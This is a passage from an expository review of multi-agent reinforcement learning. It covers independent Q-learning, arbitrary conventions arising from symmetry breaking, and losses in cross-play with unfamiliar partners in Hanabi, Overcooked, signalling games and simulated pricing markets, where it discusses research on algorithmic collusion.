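IQL can learn some tasks that require agents to act at the same time. In the 8×8 foraging task, it got a perfect score even though both agents had to lift every item together. Rewards were easy to reach on this small grid, and failed attempts carried no penalty. *Exploration with Unreliable Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Böhmer, Rashid and Whiteson, 2019) describes a harder case, in which two predators have cornered their prey and it escapes unless both attack at once. If the penalty for an escape is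 larger than the reward for a catch, independent predators don't learn the best strategy, for the same reason that learners often miss the best joint action in the climbing game.

Memory can help when agents don't see everything. In one game that Lee and colleagues tested, each of two agents knows only the other's destination, so they have to communicate. DQN agents without memory scored −66.0 and recurrent ones scored −52.8, which was closer to QMIX's −46.2 but still well behind MAPPO's −38.0. In Space Invaders, the recurrent agents did worse than those without memory, but they also lacked double Q-learning and other improvements, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

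Sharing a network often helps too. Papoudakis and colleagues found higher average returns with sharing in every setting except the repeated climbing and penalty games, although the averages alone were not conclusive. The gains tended to be larger when rewards were rare. In that case, the whole team can learn from one robot's successful delivery.

A shared reward can also make it hard for agents to tell what they contributed. Suppose an agent's good action adds 1 to the team's reward, while each teammate independently adds 0 or 1 with equal probability. The variance in reward due to teammates is 0.25 with one teammate and 2.25 with nine, so with nine the agent needs about nine times as many samples to estimate the value of its action equally well. *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that some agents may become lazy as a result, because they receive the team's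 reward even when they do little. Lee and colleagues found no harm from replacing individual rewards with a team reward in Space Invaders with only two players.

Results are weakest in games that mix cooperation with competition. In a game where three predators chase a faster prey, Lee and colleagues report a score of 3.24 for independent DQN predators and 13.4 for MAPPO predators. But each team faced a prey trained with the same method, and the DQN prey was the best at escaping. The predators also had separate networks. In a similar task, Papoudakis and colleagues used a prey with a fixed policy and predators that shared a network, and IQL scored 22.18 and MAPPO 18.52. The studies differ in too many ways to tell why their results differ, but independent predators can clearly learn to hunt together under some conditions.

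### Does training have to be centralised?

VDN, QMIX and MAPPO use central information in training, and the speaker-listener scores suggest that this can help. IQL scored −18.36, close to the score of about −17 that Papoudakis and colleagues associate with a poor solution, while QMIX and MAPPO did much better. But independent PPO reached −13.10 without central information, so the task doesn't strictly require centralised training.

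Centralised training isn't always enough either. In the warehouse tasks, VDN and QMIX failed along with IQL, while independent PPO learned to make deliveries. Central information did help PPO, mainly with four robots, which can block one another in narrow aisles. MAPPO, which uses that information in training, scored 49.42 with four robots, and independent PPO scored 31.82. With two robots, the scores were 21.16 and 20.22.

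Centralised methods also did poorly when mistakes were heavily penalised. In a version of the penalty game with 25 rounds per episode, the best possible total is 250 and the safe choice gives 50. When the penalty for a mismatch was 25 or more, all nine methods scored about 50. In the climbing game, always playing the second-best equilibrium gives 175. IQL averaged 195 in this game, while VDN, QMIX and MAPPO averaged 175.

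Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that independent PPO won 80% of its battles on one StarCraft map, while MAPPO won none. This gap probably came more from the particular versions of the methods than from MAPPO's use of central information, because the two scored almost the same on that map in a later comparison by Papoudakis and colleagues.

Central information can also help agents explore while each agent still learns its own values. Böhmer and colleagues had four agents hunt two kinds of prey on a large grid, where the more valuable prey was harder to find. Giving IQL agents a bonus for visiting unfamiliar situations sped up learning but steered them away from the best strategy. The researchers then had a central controller, which observed the whole grid and received the bonus, play half of the training episodes. The IQL agents learned from all episodes but only from the real rewards.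 Over eight seeds, they learned faster and found the best strategy, and they did not need the controller after training.

### IQL as a baseline today

IQL remains a standard baseline. *JaxMARL* (2023), a software library that can train many seeds at once on a single graphics processor, includes it alongside VDN, QMIX, independent PPO and MAPPO. But IQL's replay buffer can take up a lot of memory in large teams. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* notes that in SMAX, a simplified version of the StarCraft battles, the buffer grows with the square of the number of agents, so doubling the team takes about four times as much memory.

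*An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) tests eleven methods, including QMIX and MAPPO, on tasks such as foraging and the warehouse, but it leaves out IQL. The IQL scores from 2019 to 2022 are therefore better evidence of which tasks suit IQL than of how it ranks against the newest methods.

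## How training produces arbitrary conventions

Training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce different conventions. Self-play rewards any way of coordinating that works between the training partners. When several ways work equally well, chance events early in training determine which one the agents learn.

### Symmetry breaking

Many equivalent conventions come from the symmetries of a game. A symmetry is a relabelling of states, actions and observations that leaves the game unchanged. In their 2020 paper, Hu and colleagues give the example of a robot whose goal is in the middle of a room. If we turn the map upside down and swap "up" with "down", the robot faces the same problem as before. Formally, a relabelling φ is a symmetry if it preserves the observation probabilities, the transition probabilities and the rewards, so that

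T(φ(s), φ(**a**), φ(s')) = T(s, **a**, s')

R(φ(s), φ(**a**)) = R(s, **a**)

If both partners relabel their policies in the same way, their score stays the same:

J(φ(π₁), φ(π₂)) = J(π₁, π₂)

Self-play searches for the pair of policies with the highest J, so it can't rank these two pairs. An agent's performance with an unfamiliar partner depends on J(π₁, φ(π₂)), where only one of the two policies is relabelled. This value can be much lower, and self-play doesn't measure it.

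Symmetry breaking means treating equivalent options differently, as when all drivers in a country keep left. Independent Q-learners do this when a first lucky match starts a self-reinforcing process. If neither the starting values nor the exploration favours any label, all equivalent conventions are equally likely before a run begins, but each run ends with only one of them.

### The lever game

Hu and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers, without communicating. If both choose the same lever, they receive a reward of 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they choose different levers, they receive nothing.

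Partners who train together can settle on any of the nine better levers and earn 1. To see what happens when they meet strangers, suppose that separate runs end in one of m conventions, all equally likely. Whichever convention the first agent has, an agent from another run shares it with probability 1/m, so

expected XP = (1/m) × match + (1 − 1/m) × mismatch

With m = 9, a match worth 1 and a mismatch worth 0, the expected payoff is 1/9, or about 0.11. If both strangers chose the tenth lever, the only one they can both single out from the rules alone, they would earn 0.9.

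Self-play would favour the distinct lever only if it paid more than 1, but with strangers that lever is the better choice whenever it pays more than 1/9. If it pays between 1/9 and 1, training for the best team score leads agents away from the best choice for playing with strangers.

In an experiment with 30 seeds, self-play agents reached a reward of 1 in training but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs. These agents learned from the joint action and used exact gradients. Independent Q-learners would behave slightly differently. If all their Q-values start at 0 and they break ties at random, they will almost always settle on whichever lever gives the first match, which is the distinct lever in about one run in ten. Their average self-play (SP) score would then be 0.99 and their cross-play (XP) score 0.099, because choosing the distinct lever helps only if the partner also chose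 it.

The formula assumes that all conventions are equally likely, which is the worst case for agreement. In general, two runs agree with probability p₁² + … + pₘ², where pᵢ is the probability that a run produces convention i. If one convention emerges in 70% of runs and another in 30%, two runs agree 58% of the time, compared with 50% if both were equally likely.

A mismatch can also earn a negative reward. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, use a game with three actions. The players receive 2 if both choose the first action or both choose the second, and −2 if one chooses the first and the other the second. If either chooses the third action, they receive 1. Agents that maximise their SP score settle on the first or second action, so strangers average ½ × 2 + ½ × (−2) = 0. An agent that always chose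 the third action would earn 1 with any partner.

### How a signal acquires meaning

Agents that have to communicate also need a convention for what their actions mean. The standard model is the philosopher David Lewis's signalling game, in which a sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver chooses a response. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes the simplest version, which has two states and two signals. Two opposite codes are possible, and the players learn one of them by reinforcement. *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023) cites Brian Skyrms's view that meaning arises through symmetry breaking, when players converge on one of several possible codes.

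A game from research on zero-shot coordination adds a way to communicate without a code. In the version that Forkel and colleagues use, Alice sees a cat or a dog, each with probability ½. She can signal with a light that is on or off, pay 3 to let Bob see the animal, or end the game for a reward of 1. Bob then guesses the animal, for 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or declines to guess for 1 point. These are the scores if Bob always guesses, and names the animal correctly whenever he sees it:

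| | Bob reads "on" as cat | Bob reads "on" as dog |
|---|---|---|
| Alice turns the light on for cats | 10 | −10 |
| Alice turns the light on for dogs | −10 | 10 |
| Alice reveals the animal | 7 | 7 |

If the two codes are equally likely, unfamiliar partners who rely on the light average ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0. Revealing the animal earns 7 whichever code Bob learned.

Independent Q-learners can fix a code within a few games. Suppose all entries start at 0, α is 0.1, and the agents break ties at random. Each agent acts at most once per game, so its target is the reward that follows its action. A possible start looks like this:

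| Game | Animal | Light | Bob's guess | Reward | Alice's new entry | Bob's new entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | on | cat | 10 | 1 for "on" with a cat | 1 for "cat" after "on" |
| 2 | cat | on | cat | 10 | 1.9 for "on" with a cat | 1.9 for "cat" after "on" |
| 3 | dog | on | cat | −10 | −1 for "on" with a dog | 0.71 for "cat" after "on" |
| 4 | dog | off | dog | 10 | 1 for "off" with a dog | 1 for "dog" after "off" |

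In game 1, both choose at random and happen to succeed. In game 2, they repeat what worked. In game 3, Alice has no experience with dogs, so she chooses at random again and picks "on". Bob already reads "on" as "cat", so he guesses wrong, and the penalty teaches Alice not to use "on" for dogs. In game 4, she tries "off" and Bob guesses correctly by luck. All the positive entries now belong to the same code, and both agents will follow it from then on unless they explore. If we swap "on" and "off" throughout the table, the same events produce the opposite code.

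Revealing the animal can't compete with a code that works. If Bob reads Alice's signal correctly with probability q, the light is worth

10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10

to her, which is more than 7 if q is above 0.85. With her training partner, q approaches 1. With a stranger who is equally likely to use either code, q is ½ and the light is worth 0. With a partner who uses the opposite code, her Q-value of nearly 10 for the light is about 20 points too high.

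Revealing also does poorly at the start of training. While Bob still picks at random among his three options, using the light earns 0.33 on average and revealing earns −2.67, because revealing carries a penalty of 3 and Bob hasn't yet learned to name what he sees. Revealing needs no convention, but it still depends on Bob having learned this skill.

Hu and colleagues (2021) ran the original version of this game, in which revealing subtracts 5 from the score. They trained ten pairs by self-play and then had each Alice play with each Bob. About half the combinations scored 10 and the rest −10.

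### Conventions in larger games

The five colours in Hanabi can be relabelled in 5! = 120 ways without changing the game. Agents can use colours as a code for something unrelated to colour. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a "blue" hint that tells the partner to play the first card from the left. In their 2020 study, Hu and colleagues found that two agents from different training runs had conflicting codes. One hinted a certain colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, while the other responded to the same hint by playing its second card.

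Such conventions can also partly overlap. Suppose each run assigned the five colours at random to the five positions in a player's hand. The codes from two runs would match completely in only 1 of 120 cases, but on average they would match on one colour out of five.

Some arbitrary conventions treat all colours alike. Hu and colleagues also trained agents with Other-Play, a method that randomly relabels the colours so that agents can't give them individual meanings. One of these agents used a hint of any colour to tell its partner "play your fifth card". A partner from another run could not have known this rule.

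Seier, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL*, ran into similar problems with agents that guess whether a hidden value is 0 or 1. The agents used independent PPO and could earn rewards for matching their neighbours' guesses. During training, such agents can settle on a shared first guess, made before they have heard from anyone, so the researchers randomly swapped 0 and 1 for each agent. When the researchers rewarded only agreement, the agents learned another convention, in which they either all followed their private clues about the hidden value or all guessed the opposite. Both rules earned the same reward, so the researchers removed the clues in this case.

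### Three reasons for failing with a stranger

*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three causes of a low cross-play (XP) score. The agents may have incompatible conventions, they may have learned policies that fail in situations they never met in training, or they may simply play badly.

Their button game isolates the problem of unfamiliar situations. Alice again sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button is connected to two bulbs, one with an even number and one with an odd number, and the animal determines which one lights up. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal, for 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. He could always be right by checking whether the number is odd or even, whichever button Alice pressed, so they don't need a convention.

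Gessler and colleagues used independent Q-learning to train ten pairs of agents, in which Alice pressed buttons that lit bulbs and Bob saw the bulbs. The agents did well with their training partners (self-play) but failed with partners from other pairs (cross-play). Each Alice had settled on particular buttons, so her Bob learned only about the bulbs those buttons lit, and his Q-values for the other bulbs were unreliable. The researchers also trained a Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons at random. He saw all the bulbs during training and got a perfect score with every Alice.

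In the cat and dog game, by contrast, each Bob has seen the light both on and off many times and has accurate values for his own partner's code. More experience of these two signals wouldn't help him with a stranger, because no fixed way of reading the light works with both codes.

An incompetent agent also gets a low SP score. To check whether unfamiliar situations caused a failure, researchers can stop a failing game with a stranger and let the agent continue from that point with its training partner. If the two can't recover, the agent probably lacks experience with such situations. If they play well, a clash of conventions is the more likely cause.

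Gessler and colleagues used a related test in Overcooked. They trained ten PPO agents in the usual way and ten more that started their practice games from a wide range of situations. To collect these situations, they let agents from different runs play together and saved every tenth state. The agents still learned only with their own partners, so different runs had no chance to develop a shared convention. If this kind of training closes the gap between SP and XP, unfamiliar situations were the main problem. These are some of the average scores:

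| Kitchen | Usual training, SP and XP | Varied starts, SP and XP |
|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | 199 and 138 | 200 and 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 and 59 | 184 and 140 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 and 96 | 269 and 198 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 and 36 | 170 and 112 |
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154 and −55 | 156 and −17 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 164 and −12 | 165 and −16 |

The first three kitchens come from the original Overcooked. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the gap in these kitchens came from unfamiliar situations. This is convincing for Forced Coordination, where the gap fell from 61 points to 8. In Coordination Ring, however, 71 of the 118 points remained, and the SP score also rose, so some of the improvement in XP came from better play in general. The researchers think this kitchen probably has two equally good strategies, so part of the remaining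 gap may come from conflicting conventions.

The other three kitchens come from OvercookedV2, in which only some cooks can see the recipe. In the two Grounded Coordination kitchens, the cook who sees it can press a button to show it to the other, but pressing it carries a penalty. Agents trained by self-play avoid this penalty by agreeing on signals, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter. With unfamiliar partners, they often stalled or kept delivering the wrong dish. Varied starts left gaps of more than 170 points in both kitchens, so the main problem there was these signals. Demo Cook Simple has no such button, but the ingredient the first cook puts in the pot gives information about the recipe. Varied starts helped much more in this kitchen.

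Yu and colleagues studied how an agent's cross-play (XP) score depends on how similar its new partner is to its training partner. They had agents play Hanabi together and measured how often the training partner would have chosen the same action as the new one. With ten independent Q-learning agents and 30 possible partners, the correlation between this similarity and the score was 0.874. This fits the idea that Q-values are accurate only for partners who behave like the training partner. But the correlation can't separate two possible causes of low scores, because a partner who acts differently may both break a convention and lead the game into unfamiliar situations.

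### Measuring conventions in Hanabi

A drop in score with a new partner doesn't show which conventions the agents were using. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, proposed a more direct measure for Hanabi. For each card that a player plays, they calculate how likely it is to fail if the player takes every hint literally and counts the visible cards. The measure compares these predictions with what actually happened:

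convention gap = average predicted failure rate − actual failure rate

In one example, hints have told a player that a card is red or blue and is not a 1. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 would fit. Excluding the cards the player can see, the card could be any of eight, three of which fit. The predicted chance of failure is therefore 5/8, or 62.5%. If players fail with such cards much less often than this, the partner's choice of hints probably conveyed more than their literal content.

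Fukushima and colleagues proved that the gap approaches zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only what it has seen and been told, and the partner's choices carry no information beyond their literal content. In about two million simulated plays that met these conditions, the gap was −0.01 percentage points. A positive gap does not prove that the players have an agreed code, because it also appears when a partner simply prefers to hint at playable cards.

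The researchers applied the measure to agents that Hu and colleagues had trained with off-belief learning, which builds on independent Q-learning. Level 1 agents learn to read hints almost literally, and agents at each higher level interpret hints as if an agent one level below had given them. The human games came from an online platform whose community publishes and teaches its conventions.

| Players | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Convention gap in percentage points |
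|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.6 |
| Level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | 12.4 |
| Level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | 16.9 |
| Level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | 19.9 |
| Level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.7 |
| Human pairs | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |

Higher levels play cards that look riskier, yet they fail less often than level 1. The gap measures how much more often plays succeed than a literal reading predicts. It doesn't measure whether a new partner shares the conventions behind those plays, so a large gap doesn't mean that agents will fail with strangers. Separate runs learn similar conventions and play well together because each level builds on the one below.

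People who played with AI partners may have relied on a convention that their partners didn't share. When these people played cards that no hint had pointed to, they failed 84.3% of the time, compared with a predicted 72.2%. In human pairs, such plays failed 22.3% of the time, compared with a predicted 68.5%. However, the two sets of games involved different people, so the partner may not be the only reason for the difference.

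In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) then looked for the situations that produce the gap. At level 5, about three quarters of the gap came from cards that agents played immediately after a colour hint. A colour hint doesn't reveal a card's rank, and the predicted failure rate for these plays was 41.1%, but only 0.8% failed. The agents had in effect learned to treat a colour hint as a signal to play the card.

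Humans did about as well in this situation, but they also used a convention that the agents had hardly learned, in which a hint about one card means the partner should play another. When people played a card that had received no hints right after a colour hint about a different card, they failed 5.7% of the time, compared with a predicted 69.6%.

To test how much the agents depend on their conventions, Fukushima and Puphal blocked some of them. Whenever a level-5 agent was about to play a card right after a colour hint, they made it take its next-best action instead. This lowered the average score from 24.10 to 22.07. The agents made many of the blocked plays a turn later, so they could still use the information from the hint. When the researchers barred agents from ever playing a card if hints had revealed only its colour, the score fell by 5.77 points and the convention gap shrank to 3.5.

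They also divided the plays into narrower situations and blocked the eight that contributed most to the gap. The losses from blocking each situation separately added up to 0.77 points, but blocking all eight together lowered the score by 1.84 points. When only one situation is blocked, agents can often use the same information in another way. The individual losses were also partly due to the interruption itself. Blocking the largest of the eight situations lowered the score by 0.39 points, while blocking the same number of plays at random lowered it by 0.27.

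The agents did not retrain after these changes, and might have recovered some of the loss with practice. The losses also don't predict what happens with a stranger. In this experiment, both partners still agreed on what a colour hint meant, so a delayed play could succeed. Waiting a turn doesn't help with a stranger who gives colour hints for other reasons.

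## How much is lost with unfamiliar partners

Measured losses with partners from other training runs range from zero to more than the whole score. Only some of these measurements come from Q-learners, so the agents' training method matters when interpreting each one.

### The proportional loss

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a simple measure of the loss. They trained two independent learners together, repeated this with different seeds, and had the agents from all runs play one another. If D is the average score with training partners and O the average score with agents from other runs, the average proportional loss is

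(D − O) / D

Their agents moved around a grid and saw only part of it: 17 squares ahead, 10 to either side and 2 behind. In laser tag, a player who hits the other twice with a light beam scores a point, and the other player restarts elsewhere without losing anything. In the gathering game, the players collect apples. In the pathfinding game, both receive a point once both have reached their destinations. The scores below add up the rewards of both players:

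| Game | With training partners | With agents from other runs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Laser tag, middle map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 60.7% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfinding | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

Lanctot and colleagues report a 62.5% loss on the middle map, but their average scores give 60.7%. The loss grew with map size, and they point out that players see a smaller part of a larger map. The other two games showed almost no loss, presumably because the players could do their jobs without coordinating. One of them, the pathfinding game, rewards both players together, so a shared reward alone doesn't make agents depend on a particular partner.

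These agents learned independently, but they used Reactor, an actor-critic method, rather than Q-learning. Reactor adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, using a learned value estimate. The researchers saw similar effects with DQN but published only videos of the DQN agents, without scores.

Percentage losses are hard to compare across games because they depend on each game's zero point. A fall from 10 to 5 is a 50% loss. If every score were 10 points higher, the same agents would fall from 20 to 15, a 25% loss. Where scores can be negative, the loss can exceed 100%.

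Larger teams also make the average harder to interpret. With four players and five training runs, there are 5⁴ = 625 ways to fill the seats, and all four players come from the same run in only five of them. Many of the other 620 teams include two or three players who trained together, so the average mixes teams of complete strangers with partly familiar teams.

### Q-learners that agree across runs

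Bard and colleagues compared two agents on Hanabi. Rainbow is a Q-learning agent that combines several improvements to DQN, and ACHA is an actor-critic agent. All Rainbow players share one network and each acts on its own observations, so Rainbow is a form of IQL with parameter sharing. It trained for 100 million steps and averaged 20.64 points in two-player games with a copy of itself. ACHA trained for 20 billion steps and averaged 22.73.

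The researchers then took ten ACHA agents from separate runs and had each pair play 1,000 games. Every agent scored at least 20 with a copy of itself, but scores dropped sharply with the others. Some agents scored practically zero with every unfamiliar partner. The same happened in four-player games, where one agent joined three copies of another. Scores fell partly because the agents had learned different codes. One used colour hints to tell its partner that the fourth card was safe to discard, while another used different colours to indicate which card to play.

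Rainbow agents from different runs had learned nearly the same strategy. For example, after a hint about 1s, two agents from separate runs played their newest card 50% and 54% of the time. The agents mostly hinted at ranks, usually to show that the partner's newest card was playable. They gave colour hints a quarter to a third as often as ACHA agents did, and showed no sign of giving particular colours special meanings.

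Bard and colleagues considered the Rainbow agents so similar that they included only one in the cross-play test. Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (2020) tested Rainbow agents with each other in *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners*. They trained five agents for 37.5 to 55 million steps each and had every pair play 1,000 games. The average score was 18.55 for agents playing with themselves and 18.80 for agents from different runs. The cross-play average was slightly higher partly because the weakest agent scored 17.79 with itself and did better with each of the others.

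So these Q-learners lost nothing with partners from other runs. Bard and colleagues suggest two reasons but tested neither. Rainbow has no memory beyond the last action, so it can't learn conventions that rely on a longer history. It also explores heavily at first, and the early games all end with the loss of the third life and a score of zero. This moves the Q-values in every run towards zero, so the runs may in effect start learning from the same values.

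### A pool of a hundred Hanabi agents

Q-learners with more memory can disagree much more. In *Continuous Coordination As a Realistic Scenario for Lifelong Learning*, Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues (2021) trained more than 100 Hanabi agents by self-play, all with recurrent networks based on R2D2. For their cross-play matrix, they took ten agents from each of ten methods and had every pair play 5,000 games. The methods were IQL, VDN and SAD, alone or combined with two additions: Other-Play, which randomly relabels the colours, and an extra training task in which the agent predicts its own hand and the program corrects it. Each method's ten agents used five network designs, with two seeds each.

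The table shows scores with three kinds of partner. Partners "from the same method" are the nine other agents trained in the same way, and the "mixed group" has 20 agents, two from each method.

| Agent | With itself | Same method | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, one agent | 23.89 | 8.67 | 8.23 |
| IQL with hand prediction, one agent | 23.80 | 21.05 | 17.84 |
| SAD, average of ten | 23.78 | 4.38 | 8.40 |
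| SAD with hand prediction, average of ten | 23.82 | 21.15 | 17.01 |

The first agent lost 64% of its score when paired with other IQL agents. Nekoei and colleagues chose it because it had the lowest XP score of the IQL agents, so a typical IQL agent in this pool probably lost less. It still did better with other IQL agents than the average SAD agent did with other SAD agents. The IQL agent that had also learned to predict its hand lost only 12%.

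It is hard to give a single figure for the loss that IQL causes, because IQL agents playing the same game lost nothing in one experiment and between 12% and 64% in another. The larger losses of recurrent agents fit the idea that Rainbow's short memory limits its choice of conventions, but the recurrent agents also differed from Rainbow in other ways, such as how they explored and how well they played.

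The researchers then tested whether meeting several partners makes an agent better with strangers. They took the IQL agent with the low XP score and trained it with five partners in turn, for up to 200 million steps each. Three of these partners had learned with VDN, one with VDN and Other-Play, and one with IQL and Other-Play. The partners no longer learned, and they did badly with one another, so the agent couldn't rely on a single convention. To keep it from forgetting earlier partners, the researchers drew half of each training batch from games with the current partner and half from stored games with the previous ones. They also trained another version with all five at once. Afterwards, the agents played with the mixed group without further learning.

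| Partner | Before | After five partners in turn | After five partners at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | 23.89 | 20.91 | 20.93 |
| Other IQL agents | 8.67 | 15.73 | 16.05 |
| Mixed group | 8.23 | 16.32 | 17.88 |

The agent's scores with unfamiliar partners nearly doubled or more than doubled, while its score with a copy of itself fell by about three points. A typical agent would probably gain less, because this one had so much room to improve. The IQL agent with hand prediction went through the same training and gained only 1.33 points with the mixed group, reaching 19.17. The mixed group included agents made with the same methods as the five training partners, so some of these unfamiliar partners may have played in familiar ways.

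During this training, the learner's score with partners it had not yet met typically rose when it began training with a new partner, then fell as training continued. The researchers suspect that it first learned skills that work with many partners and later became too specialised to the current one.

Without stored games, an agent could lose much of what it had learned as it specialised. One such agent ended with an average score of 0.39 with the five partners, on a scale where 1 stands for 25 points. Its scores with earlier partners had dropped by an average of 0.60 from their best level. With stored games and a different update rule, the final average was 0.50 and the drop was only 0.05. Fifty updates with each partner just before the test raised the first agent's average to 0.52, so some of the loss could be repaired quickly.

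### Is Q-learning to blame?

OvercookedV2 shows that agents trained without Q-learning can lose just as much. Gessler and colleagues trained PPO agents by self-play. With unfamiliar partners, the agents' scores fell from 172 to 36 on Demo Cook Simple and from 154 to −55 on Grounded Coordination Simple. By the formula of Lanctot and colleagues, these are losses of 79% and 136%.

*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) also reports results for other kitchens, including two where the cooks have to establish a convention during the game. Self-play agents' average scores fell from 145 with training partners to −81 with strangers in one of these, and from 194 to −30 in the other. These averages, taken over ten seeds with 500 games per pairing, hide a lot of variation. On Demo Cook Simple, the standard deviation was 19 with training partners and 82 with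 strangers, so some pairs of strangers must have scored much higher than others.

PPO agents have the same problem in Yokai, a cooperative card game. Chirra and colleagues cite average scores of 7.5 points in self-play and 1.6 in cross-play for independent PPO, in a version with nine cards and perfect memory. The cross-play score depends strongly on the entropy setting, which controls how random the agents' choices are in training.

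Comparing the methods gives a fairly clear answer:

| Agents | Learning method | Loss across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, largest map | Independent actor-critic | 72% |
| Overcooked, Demo Cook Simple | PPO | 79% |
| Hanabi, SAD | Q-learning with summed values | 82% |
| Hanabi, IQL with the lowest XP score | Independent Q-learning | 64% |
| Hanabi, IQL with hand prediction | Independent Q-learning | 12% |
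| Hanabi, Rainbow | Independent Q-learning | None |

The percentages come from different games, so they can't be used to rank the methods. But large losses occur with and without Q-learning, and with and without independent learning, so neither is needed to cause the problem. The agents with large losses all learned from games with their own training partners, in tasks with several incompatible ways to succeed.

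Self-play doesn't always lead to failure with unfamiliar partners, since Rainbow also trained through self-play and didn't fail with them. Something else in the training, possibly limited memory or the hand prediction task, may lead every run to the same convention.

Chirra and colleagues provide further evidence for this. They asked large language models to write programs that play Overcooked, and told them that the programs would have to coordinate with independently written ones. While improving a program, a model could test it only by pairing it with a copy of itself. On Demo Cook Simple, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 200 with partners from the same run and 196 with partners from other runs. On Grounded Coordination Simple, both averages were 134. Separate runs of one language model may make similar choices because they share the same prior knowledge, but programs by different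 families of models were also compatible. So agents can avoid arbitrary conventions even if they practice only with themselves, provided that something other than the practice score guides their choices.

### Pricing agents

Q-learners with separate rewards can also come to depend on one another. Economists study this in simulated markets where two firms sell similar products and repeatedly set prices. In the version by Calvano and colleagues (2020), each firm's agent uses an ordinary Q-table. It sees both prices from the last round, picks one of 15 prices, and receives its own firm's profit as a reward. When both firms charge about 1.47, neither can gain in a single round by changing its price alone. Their joint profit is highest when both charge about 1.93. Agents that train together usually end up charging well above 1.47. This outcome, known as algorithmic collusion, benefits the firms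 at their customers' expense.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of agents in this market and then switched off learning and exploration. They measured collusion with an index that is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the price that maximizes joint profit. Pairs that had trained together averaged 0.669. In 2,000 random pairings of agents from different runs, the average was 0.134, which is 80% lower. This corresponds to a price drop from about 1.78 to 1.53, and 7.4% of the new pairs charged less than the competitive price.

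Agents that had settled on the same price with their old partners did just as badly, with an average of 0.138, so a mismatch in prices does not explain the failure. The agents differ in how they respond to other prices. With 15 prices for each firm, an agent can face 15 × 15 = 225 situations. As exploration fades, a pair keeps visiting the few situations around its usual prices, and the Q-table entries for all the others are based on little experience. A new rival responds differently and leads the agent into these rarely visited situations. Agents in the button game in the last section failed for a similar reason, because they met signals they had hardly seen in training.

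The agents also failed to benefit from a cooperative rival. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso programmed a rival to charge a high price until the agent undercut it, and then to charge the competitive price forever. Of 2,048 agents, 1,577 undercut this rival within four rounds.

An earlier experiment in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2022) found a similar collapse, using 20 possible prices and an index based on profits. During training the index was between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on the firms' costs. When agents met rivals from runs that differed only in the seed, profits fell to the competitive level on average and didn't recover with longer play without learning. When the new rival also had different costs from the old one, the index fell by an average of 72%, calculated with the formula of Lanctot and colleagues. Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute the losses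 to overfitting to the training partner. As an example, they show two pairs that had settled on the same high price but reacted differently when one firm cut its price.

Collusion largely recovered when the agents resumed learning, but slowly. The original training had taken more than two million rounds on average, and a real firm would lose money while its agent relearned.

According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, Calvano and colleagues had already tested unfamiliar partners in 2020 by pairing agents from different runs, with learning switched on. The agents' gain over competitive profits, as a share of the largest possible gain, fell from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of rounds. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge the loss, calling the coordination "almost completely pair-specific".

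The dispute is about what the agents have learned with their training partners. In a later paper, Calvano and colleagues argue that the collusion is genuine. If one agent cuts its price, the other responds by cutting its own, and both then return to high prices. The response makes the first cut unprofitable, so it looks like a punishment that keeps the agreement stable. They also note that the level of collusion depends on how much the agents value future profits.

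Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirm that a one-round price cut would lose money in 92% of their pairs. But they also calculated that the best plan against a partner's fixed strategy would raise an agent's profit by 17.5% on average. At least one agent could have done better in all but one of the 1,024 pairs, so those pairs were not at an equilibrium. They kept their prices high partly because neither agent ever tried the plans that would have earned them more. The agents' learned values were therefore unreliable even with their own training partners once play left its usual path. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) reaches the related conclusion, from 80 training runs, that the agents' strategies seem to depend more on changes in each other's behaviour than on an understanding of the market.

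These results are stronger evidence about Q-learning than about real markets. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes that there is little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

### Are other training runs a fair test?

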